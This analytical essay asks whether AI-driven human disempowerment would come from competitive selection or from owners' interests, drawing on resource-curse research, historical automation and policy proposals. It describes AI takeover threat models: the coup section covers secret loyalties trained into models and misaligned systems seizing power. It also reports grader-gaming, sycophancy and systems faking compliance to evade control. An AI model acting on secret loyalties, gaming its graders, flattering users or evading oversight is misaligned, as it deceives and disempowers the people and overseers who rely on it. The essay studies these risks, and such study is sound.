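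But a rule that protects weak machines may not protect people. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to respect one another's property while taking ours, as stronger groups have often done to wealthy but powerless ones. Between 1536 and 1541, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and seized their estates, and the Crown then sold much of the land. English property law survived, and the buyers became some of its strongest defenders. Everyone could tell the buyers from the monks, and machines could tell themselves from humans just as easily.

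Workers today could outvote pensioners and seize their savings, but they expect to be pensioners themselves one day. Machines lack this reason to respect human property, since they won't become human. Their respect for it would have to come from their training, their dealings with other machines, or the threat of punishment for theft by people, who so far staff the courts, police and armies.

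## Whether rulers would still need the population

Human soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, so rulers have usually had to offer people something in return for their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army drawn from the whole population had a reason to extend political rights.

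Machines could end rulers' need for people as taxpayers, enforcers and officials. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their money by taxing the companies that ran those systems. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace soldiers and police. AI systems could also draft laws, judge cases and process benefit claims, without the discretion that lets a human official soften a cruel rule.

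Even dictators depend on soldiers. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a government that badly mistreats the part of the population its soldiers come from risks that the army will revolt or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd because their relatives may be in it, a reason that doesn't apply to armed drones.

People would not necessarily lose their rights as soon as they stopped being useful to the state. Democracies let people vote whether or not they have jobs, and they support many people who can neither work nor fight. But those people have always had allies among voters whom the state does need. Nobody knows whether rights would survive if the state needed no one, because no state has ever been in that position.

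### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series, uses this history to forecast the effects of AI. It argues that governments and large companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because these make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. Technology companies have offered programmers free meals and laundry to keep them from leaving for competitors. If AI could do every job more cheaply, this spending would stop paying for itself. Governments and companies would invest in machines instead, and people without earnings would have little power to object.

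Laine had already made the argument in the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Many readers thought it was about inequality between people, so Laine later added a note explaining that the main worry is a society with less reason to care about humans.

Drago and Laine also answer the objection that people will keep paying for human work. Most parents might prefer a human teacher, they argue, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no reason to fund the school. This is a good answer for jobs that depend on public money, but a weaker one for nurses and musicians whom the owners of machines would pay directly.

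Even a generous government might not be able to help. Drago and Laine think that a country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. This part of their forecast doesn't depend on what rulers want, and is a version of the selection account in which states are the competitors.

Governments would not stop depending on workers overnight. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of gross domestic product (GDP) that a government could raise by taxing labour:

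maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 52% of GDP when capital receives 30% of income, 26% when it receives 70%, and 5% when it receives 95%. Governments collect far less than 52% of GDP from labour today, so they could continue to rely on taxing labour for some time, but not once the economy is almost fully automated.

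Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse than countries with more varied economies. Their main examples are rentier states, which live largely on income from a resource instead of taxes on their people's work. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By contrast, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. If AI companies came to provide as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

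Oil money doesn't always leave people poor. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since then. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, it fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues, who also compare AI to oil, write that most people in rentier states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality.

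Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers share oil money when that threat is credible, and Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province when he came to power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people living under a ruler with advanced AI, because the ruler could detect most plots early and send drones against the rest. A ruler who gave in could also return to repression later.

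They expect AI to be worse than oil in two other ways. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, offices and army, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out. AI could do all that work and would never run out.

In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the danger. An oil field stays valuable for years, but an AI company has to keep building better models to stay ahead of its competitors. If competition pushed prices down to cost, AI companies would have little profit to tax. The gains would go to their customers and to the owners of scarce things such as land and power stations. But governments could tax those owners instead, so this is little comfort to people who own nothing and have no work to sell.

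### What oil has done to governments

Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, although the relationship varied a good deal between regions.

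Something in a country's history might still explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to rule this out with data going back to 1800 and statistical models that compare each country with its own past. They found no systematic tendency for resources to make countries less democratic.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) analysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, since no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept harsher contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic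 at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person.

Oil hindered democracy only once governments received the money. This is the most useful finding for thinking about AI, because private companies own most AI today. If AI follows the same pattern, profits that stay with companies will do less to entrench rulers than profits that governments tax or seize. But people without wages may need the government to collect that money and pass it on to them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic power over its citizens. The comparison is also limited because foreign oil companies took their profits abroad, while American AI companies can spend theirs on American politics.

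The effect seems to be partly reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic over the same period anyway, so the researchers also measured each country against the general trend among the 36, and found that democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points after 15 years. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, which fits the idea that rulers concede more when they need their people's money. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. A government that lived off AI might never have to make these concessions, because its income wouldn't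 run out.

Oil has had less consistent effects on countries that were already democracies. Ross found that some studies show oil making them more stable, while others show no such benefit. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Guyana recently discovered huge oil reserves, but Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that oil had not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

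Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, but they quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it discovered oil. A study of 100 developing countries by Bergougui and Murshed (2020) also suggests that earlier institutions matter. It found evidence of a political resource curse when the researchers did not control for institutions that already promoted democracy.

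The oil evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that AI income would keep dictators in power than to the claim that it would destroy democracies. It can't settle what would happen if a government needed nobody, because most of Norway's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, most Norwegian adults still work, and every oil state still relies on human soldiers.

### How a small group could take power

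An elite might not wait for democracy to decay. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If machines replaced soldiers, coup leaders could avoid such refusals.

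A takeover by a small group would begin when armies, government offices and AI companies gave machines work that people used to do. The group would then need unchecked control of those machines. A head of state could commission military systems that obeyed no one else. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the models could pass on this loyalty when they helped to build their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Once in power, the group could govern without the cooperation of the people it had overthrown.

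This is the most violent form of the ownership account, although it depends on effective control rather than legal title. A president, for example, controls the army without owning it.

The prediction is that the elite would win and then shrink. A dictator whose generals command human troops has to keep the generals happy. If the troops are machines that the dictator controls directly, the generals have nothing to bargain with, and neither do the financiers and engineers who helped with the coup. Some members of the new ruling class might therefore have helped make themselves unnecessary.

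The plan also depends on machines that stay loyal after they have taken over. The OpenAI model that Højmark and colleagues tested late in its training tended to do whatever it believed its grader rewarded. A coup leader could not safely rely on a model like that once the model controlled the army and nobody could grade it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that the leader would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

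Anyone who gives an AI a secret loyalty has to hide it from colleagues, testers and customers. A group with powerful AI may also face rivals whose AI is nearly as good, so the danger is greatest if one company or government gets far ahead of the rest.

### How people could lose influence with nobody in charge

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way for people to lose power without anybody seizing it. It can be put in five steps:

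1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
2. Companies, governments and individuals hand more and more tasks to AI, each for an ordinary reason such as cost, speed or companionship.
3. Strikes, boycotts and protests lose their force as the systems come to need people less.
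4. Losses in one system spread to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which helps it to replace more of them.
5. People can no longer command resources or change what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Harmful ideas have always been common, but the damage they could do was limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could also hold and spread ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers.

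An early example of a machine personality spreading by accident is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of instruction, though companies now usually train their products not to do this. Sydney did little harm. People did most of the copying because they found it interesting, so the case does not show that a machine personality can thrive without a human audience.

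People may also welcome losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. Such ratings can be used in training, as they were when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

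Gradual disempowerment fits the selection account because those who refuse to delegate to AI lose ground to those who do. The elite would also fare differently than in a coup, where the winners get what they wanted, at least at first. In the gradual case, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They keep their offices, but both they and the voters gradually lose control of the important decisions. An owner or president might be among the last to lose influence, and might not notice when it happens.

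The two routes could also combine. People who had already lost their jobs and their place in the army would struggle to resist a coup, so gradual displacement could make a sudden seizure of power easier.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that could slow or stop the process. Jedlička attributes this omission to a form of technological determinism, in which technology advances and society merely adjusts.

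Jedlička finds the role of interpretation missing. People act on what they believe is happening, so if enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to stop it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", because the expectation of superhuman AI changes society before the AI exists, and may prevent it from ever existing.

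Organised conflict is another possibility. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and the Writers Guild of America won rules on the use of AI after its strike in 2023. Jedlička points out that the workers under threat now include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Other people will depend on the AI industry for their living and may defend it, so politics could divide into "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

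Countries would probably respond differently from one another, too. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while China's Communist Party can control both the industry and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore doubts the global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly. They expect AI-equipped security forces to predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on the government. But needing human soldiers restrains a government only if the soldiers take the rebels' side. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. The rising failed, even though those troops were human and could have refused.

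Jedlička concedes that society might drift for a long time, much as the gradual scenarios describe, before a revolt broke out with little warning, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance has the best chance while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, so Jedlička could be right about the next few years even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about what follows.

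## How to tell the two explanations apart

The Luddites blamed their employers for the machines they smashed. An employer might have replied that rivals would ruin any mill without machines. Both could have been right, since most events have more than one cause. The selection and ownership accounts conflict only if they predict different results when owners change or competition stops.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

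In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the days had become shorter and a mass of cold air had arrived. These are proximate causes, which act on the individual bird. Another answer is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so the birds that flew south left more descendants. This is an ultimate cause, which explains why warblers respond to shorter days at all.

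Suppose a bank lets an AI agent approve loans. The proximate cause may be that its owners wanted to spend less on wages, and the ultimate cause may be that banks with less thrifty owners have closed. In that case both explanations are true, and the owners could describe their motives honestly without mentioning selection.

An ultimate explanation, in this case natural selection, still needs its own evidence. If banks with human loan officers are doing just as well as banks that use an AI agent, selection hasn't favoured the agent, and the owners' wishes explain the decision to use it better.

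### Cohen and Elster on functional explanation

People who hold the ownership account sometimes explain a practice by saying that it serves the ruling class. This is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can have good reason to accept such an explanation before we know the mechanism behind it. For example, naturalists could reasonably believe that animals had certain organs because those organs were useful, even before anyone had discovered natural selection.

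The social theorist Jon Elster, who had also written sympathetically about Marxism, replied that functional explanations need a mechanism. Almost any practice benefits the ruling class in some way. Marx observed that a ruling class grows stronger by admitting the ablest people from below. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why banks lend to talented people with no property, since the banks may simply expect to be repaid.

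Elster held that a benefit to a group explains a practice only under these conditions:

1. The practice causes the benefit.
2. The benefit is good for the group.
3. The people who follow the practice don't intend the benefit.
4. The group doesn't realise that the practice causes it.
5. The benefit keeps the practice going through its effects on the group.

A flattering AI model could meet all five. Flattery attracts subscribers, their money keeps the model in use, and the company may not know why people like the model. If managers discover the reason and keep the flattery on purpose, their intentions explain it instead, and the same model becomes a case that moves from the selection account towards the ownership account.

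Elster accepted functional explanations in biology, where natural selection provides the mechanism, but rejected them in social science. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms supports functional explanation better than Cohen's appeal to general laws. Alchian's argument about which firms survive supplies one possible mechanism. If strict supervision makes mills more profitable, it will spread even if no mill owner thinks about the interests of mill owners as a group.

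Competition between firms favours what helps an individual firm, which may not help owners as a class. Suppose there are 1,000 equal companies, and a political campaign costing $10 million would save them a total of $50 million in taxes. A company that paid for the whole campaign would save $50,000 in taxes but lose $9.95 million overall, while each rival would save $50,000 without paying anything. Selection between firms would therefore work against paying for the campaign. If the campaign happens anyway, owners probably organised it, perhaps through a trade association that makes every member contribute.

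### Dafoe on competition and choice

Technological determinism is the idea that technology advances and society merely adjusts. Its critics reply that people choose which technologies to build and how to use them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile these views in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). In his theory of military–economic adaptationism, people make choices, but economic and military competition limits which choices last. If countries that refuse to build railways lose their wars to countries that build them, the surviving countries will have railways whatever their citizens preferred.

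Dafoe suggests that each side may be right at a different scale. A ten-year study of one workshop will show managers and workers arguing over what to do, while a comparison of whole continents over several centuries is more likely to show competition removing the losers. The theory is also compatible with the ownership account, because owners can still choose freely among about equally competitive options.

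In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad used two centuries of data and found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This is good evidence that rivalry speeds adoption, but it doesn't show who gains from the technology.

Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door. Inventing something opens the door, and using the invention is going through it. The comparison is a useful reminder that people choose whether to take each step. But a country that chooses not to use an invention may still face a neighbour that uses it.

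### Two counterfactual tests

Imagine replacing the owners with people who want something different, while keeping the competition. If the outcome stays the same, selection explains it. Then imagine keeping the owners but removing the competition. If the outcome stays the same, the owners' interests explain it. Together, the tests have four possible results:

| | The outcome stays without competition | The outcome changes without competition |
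|---|---|---|
| **It stays with different owners** | Either cause would be enough, or something else explains it | Selection explains it |
| **It changes with different owners** | The owners' interests explain it | It needs both causes |

An outcome in the top left might occur because a machine is better for everybody. For example, even a worker-owned monopoly would probably buy electric lights.

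A change of owners can help tell the two explanations apart only if the new owners want something different, so replacing one set of profit-seeking shareholders with another doesn't help. Nobody can rerun history, so historians have to look for real cases that come close, such as state-owned factories or companies with patents that protect them from competition. These cases usually differ in other ways too.

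### Numerically controlled machine tools

Machine tools cut metal into parts, and in the 1940s skilled machinists still guided most of them by hand. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways of automating them. With record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made one part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape was then played back to make more. With numerical control, programmers turned an engineering drawing into a list of numerical instructions, so the machinist no longer supplied the skill.

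Industry chose numerical control partly, Noble argues, because managers wanted power over machinists, who in 1946 had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. A visitor to a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do." A consulting engineer at the company told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management."

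Noble concedes that there were other reasons to choose numerical control over record-playback. Record-playback couldn't make the most complex aircraft parts, and numerical control promised larger savings on templates and other equipment. The US Air Force also spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories.

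This subsidy nearly removed market competition. Aircraft companies' contracts covered their costs and added a profit, so the companies could afford machines that an ordinary business could not. Price competition therefore can't explain why they adopted numerical control. Military competition might explain it, because the Air Force wanted faster aircraft, whose wings were hard to machine with older methods.

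Numerical control later succeeded in ordinary markets. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that Japanese companies designed cheaper machines without the costly sensors of the American ones, and dominated production by the early 1970s. But this doesn't show that record-playback would have lost if someone had spent similar sums on improving it, because competition can select only from machines that have been developed.

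Noble also compares two similar plants with different owners, which comes close to observing a change of owners. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the machines' programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had similar machines, products and staff numbers, the operators routinely edited them. If a program failed at night at General Electric, the machine was likely to stand idle until the programmers returned in the morning. The company gave up this output to keep control over its workers, which is good evidence for the ownership account.

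But state ownership may not explain the difference. Noble gives more credit to Kongsberg's powerful union, and says the arrangement was unusual even in Norway. Boustan and colleagues also found that unions mattered in the United States, where the industries most exposed to computerised tools gained union jobs and lost non-union ones as the tools spread. Who benefits from a machine can therefore depend on workers' bargaining power, which neither test changes directly.

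Some people in the industry rejected Noble's argument. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die business, wrote that small workshops had adopted numerical control because it was practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. In Kuttner's experience it worked only if an experienced machinist was in charge. Kuttner also claimed that small workshops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of them.

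The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, visited seven small workshops and three large manufacturers for *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*. The smallest workshop had 10 employees, while an aircraft manufacturer had 40,000 in its commercial division alone. The report says that managers at every company wanted more control over production, although nothing in the technology required it. Selection could explain why such different companies wanted the same thing, but so could their owners' interests, since all of the companies depended on hired workers.

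### Marglin and Landes on factories

Before factories, many English spinners and weavers worked at home with materials that a merchant supplied. Marglin (1974) argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* that employers moved this work into factories more to control how long and how hard people worked than because factories were technically superior. As evidence, Marglin pointed out that some early factories used the same hand looms and spinning jennies as home workers.

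The historian David Landes replied in 1986 that employers had always wanted more control, but that factories couldn't compete with cheap cottage work until they had powered machines. The economist Paul Samuelson had earlier raised another difficulty for arguments like Marglin's. If capitalists contribute nothing, workers could borrow the money for machines, run their own workshops and sell at a lower price.

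Competition rewards low costs, however, and an employer can cut costs without improving the technology. Suppose a weaver at home makes 8 yards of cloth in 8 hours and earns 8 pence, so each yard costs a penny in wages. If a factory makes the weaver work 12 hours for the same 8 pence, each yard costs two-thirds of a penny, although the weaver produces no more per hour. Weavers who owned their workshop and insisted on working only 8 hours would have to accept less pay or lose their customers. Marglin could therefore be right about why employers built factories even if competition explains why factories spread.

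In *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, Berg (1988) criticises both Marglin and Landes. Workers couldn't easily borrow, and many were already in debt to the merchants who employed them, which partly answers Samuelson. The machines Landes considered efficient also spread less readily than his argument suggests. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had about 20,000 spinning jennies, while France had fewer than 900.

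Berg's most revealing example is Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine patented in 1769. A replica in London's Science Museum works well when someone turns it by hand, so people could have used small water frames at home. But Arkwright and his partners licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. One historian Berg quotes suspects they feared cottagers would copy it in private. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of using the machine on a small scale.

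The patent removed most of the competition, and the owners still chose the factory. Their interests therefore explain how this machine entered industry. Competition returned in 1785, but by then it was between mills.

Small workshops survived for a long time elsewhere, including silk workshops in Lyon and metalworking shops in Birmingham. Berg cites Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who argue that these craft economies used flexible and highly productive machines but eventually lost out in international competition. This fits Dafoe's point about scale, because a region could organise work in its own way for generations and still have to give that up later.

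### From water to steam

Andreas Malm argues in *Fossil Capital* (2016) that British cotton mills switched from water to steam even though water power was still cheaper. Water mills had to be near suitable rivers, often far from towns, so mill owners had to build cottages to attract workers and had trouble replacing strikers. A steam mill could be in a town full of people looking for work.

Legal limits on working hours also made steam more attractive. A water mill could make up for time lost in a dry spell by working longer days, but the limits, especially the Ten Hours Act of 1847, made this harder. Workers had campaigned for the Act, so their success gave owners another reason to burn coal.

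Reservoirs could have made water power more reliable. A company at Greenock in Scotland began supplying mills from reservoirs in 1827. But mill owners around Manchester would have had to share the cost and let someone else regulate the river, and Malm argues that their rivalry prevented this.

A more conventional explanation is that the best sites on rivers were already taken, coal was cheap in Lancashire and steam engines were improving. If so, almost any owner would have switched to steam eventually, and Malm has mainly explained the timing.

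If Malm is right, the switch probably needed both causes. A mill that belonged to its workers would have had less reason to fear strikes and might have stayed by the river. A single company that owned every mill in a valley could have built the reservoirs without negotiating with rivals. Both examples are guesses, and the evidence for them is weaker than Malm's evidence about the owners' motives.

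### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, when rival lords were fighting for control of the country. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family defeated its last major rivals in 1615. Its government then restricted gun-making, and production fell. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argues that the samurai, the warrior class, welcomed the decline of guns because a farmer with a gun could kill a highly trained swordsman.

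Japan is the clearest historical case of competition ending while the ruling class stayed in place. While the lords were fighting one another, they couldn't reject guns without risking defeat, whatever they thought of them. Once the wars ended, they were free to favor swords. Then, in 1853, the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Within about twenty years, Japan had imported modern rifles and started to conscript commoners into its army.

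The return of competition also hurt the samurai, who had benefited from its absence. In the 1870s a new government, many of whose leaders were former samurai, abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords in public. If the interests of the ruling class had decided the outcome, these privileges should have survived.

Perrin exaggerated how far Japan gave up guns. The historian David Howell showed in 2009 that villagers kept many of them to protect their crops from animals. Armies also need fewer weapons in peacetime, so production would have fallen even if the samurai had liked guns. The case is better evidence that competition forces rulers to adopt weapons than that rulers will abandon them when competition stops.

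### What to look for in AI

If companies with very different owners give AI agents the same powers and drop the same safeguards, selection becomes a more likely explanation. This inference holds only if the owners differ in their aims as well as their legal form. A charity, a family firm and a state-owned company may all want to spend less on wages, much as the managers of OTA's ten companies all wanted more control over production. Companies can also become alike because they hire the same engineers, buy from the same suppliers or obey the same regulator.

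A practice is more informative if it helps a company but harms its owners, or the reverse. If owners tried to keep people in charge of important decisions and repeatedly gave up because they were losing customers, that would support the selection account. If owners feared losing control and so denied staff an AI system that would make them more productive, that would support the ownership account. General Electric's idle machines are an example of this.

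Another comparison is between banks and organisations that face little competition, such as tax offices, which can't lose taxpayers to a rival. If tax offices hand decisions to AI as quickly as banks do, competition for customers probably isn't the main reason, although a government may still be trying to save money or keep up with other countries.

The date of the evidence matters too. Arkwright's partners chose large mills while they had a patent, and the choice persisted after the patent ended. While a few AI companies are far ahead of everyone else, they could likewise decide how people use agents. Studies from those years would support the ownership account, even if later competition made the decision almost impossible to reverse.

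The most direct test is whether owners can slow down when they want to. If a company delays a powerful model for a year and keeps its customers, investors and staff, competition left it more freedom than its rivals may admit. If it loses them and abandons the delay, or if investors replace its leaders, that supports the natural selection explanation.

A company that says it can't slow down because of competition may not want to. If its rivals agree to slow down and outsiders can check that they have, a company that was only responding to competition should slow down too. If it speeds up to take their customers, its owners' aims are a better explanation than pressure from rivals.

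## What each explanation implies for policy

If competition forces companies to hand decisions to machines, a rule binding every competitor would let their owners stop. If the owners want to do so even without that pressure, somebody has to take away some of their power. Either remedy needs an authority strong enough to overrule the owners, and ambitious people would want to capture it.

### Controlling which machines get copied

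Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the most sweeping demand. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI systems' reproduction to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", because any gap in control favours the systems that can evade it. But people have already downloaded open-weight models, and no government can recall the files. Governments would instead have to control the computers that run the copies, which means inspecting every large data centre in the world.

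Strict enforcement can also backfire. In Lo and Zhao's model, only moderate penalties for ignoring human interests produce real compliance, because weak ones don't deter and strong ones favour systems that fake compliance or evade control. The model also suggests that people will check systems too little on their own, since everyone benefits from the checking but only the checkers pay for it. That is a good reason to fund inspectors through taxes. Temporary enforcement wouldn't be enough either, because good behaviour erodes once the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

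Rana and Singh propose more practical measures. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of each agent's instructions, memories, tools and reward models, so an inspector could trace bad behavior from one version to the next. An agent could not rent cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature and have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. An inspector could check most of this, but Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds without giving numbers, so a regulator would still have to decide how much memory or copying is too much.

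Hendrycks wants to reduce competitive pressure through institutions that encourage companies and states to cooperate. One idea is an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, in which AI agents would jointly restrain any agent that tried to dominate. People would then depend on the Leviathan staying loyal. *Instrumental succession* also argues that governance has to cover the conduct of companies and states as well as AI systems, but it opposes "unnecessary guardrails" on AI capabilities and supports gradually moving people out of some oversight roles.

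### Spreading income and ownership

Trammell and Patel would tax capital itself, at rates that rise with wealth, to keep both income and power widely distributed. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and add to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. People care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, so a tax on inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would.

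Owners can avoid a tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, as it might in a fully automated economy, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories also don't need a local workforce, so they could be built in a desert, on a ship in international waters or eventually in outer space.

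Today other countries can easily punish a tax haven because its economy is small. A haven full of self-sufficient factories might outgrow the rest of the world and threaten any country that tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax needs international coordination, which they expect to become harder. They also suggest a minimum spending rate, which would stop the fortunes of the most patient owners from outgrowing all the others. American foundations already have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, although that would hardly slow a fortune that grew by 50% a year.

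A token tax would be easier to start with. Irwin and colleagues propose charging developers a percentage of what they bill for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Developers already count tokens for billing, and the cloud company that runs the model would check the count. If it couldn't verify the count from outside, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, auditors would look inside the system. The money would go to the country where people use the model, so Kenya could collect revenue when people there use a model running in Virginia.

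The proposal has two weaknesses as a remedy for concentrated ownership. It covers only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a business that replaced its accountants with AI agents would pay no tax on the agents' tokens. It also relies on cloud companies to audit AI developers, but several of those companies own stakes in developers or sell their own models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that is both cloud provider and developer, but that company would still be auditing itself. They also list models that users run on their own computers as an unsolved problem.

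A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of the profits without taxing each sale. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money since 1982. Matching Norway's fund, at $300,000 per person, would cost the United States about $100 trillion, more than three times its yearly output, so the government would probably have to take shares in AI companies while they were still cheap. Norway's fund normally can't own more than 10% of a company's voting shares. That limit keeps the state from running companies, but also means the fund spreads income much more than control. A fund without such a limit would give whichever government was in power control of the machines and an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work.

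Governments could use antitrust law to directly limit who controls AI companies, by blocking mergers or forcing Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic. But smaller companies might find safeguards harder to afford, and antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September 2026 plan for slowing AI that some of the most useful coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support, according to Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

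### One decision-making body or many

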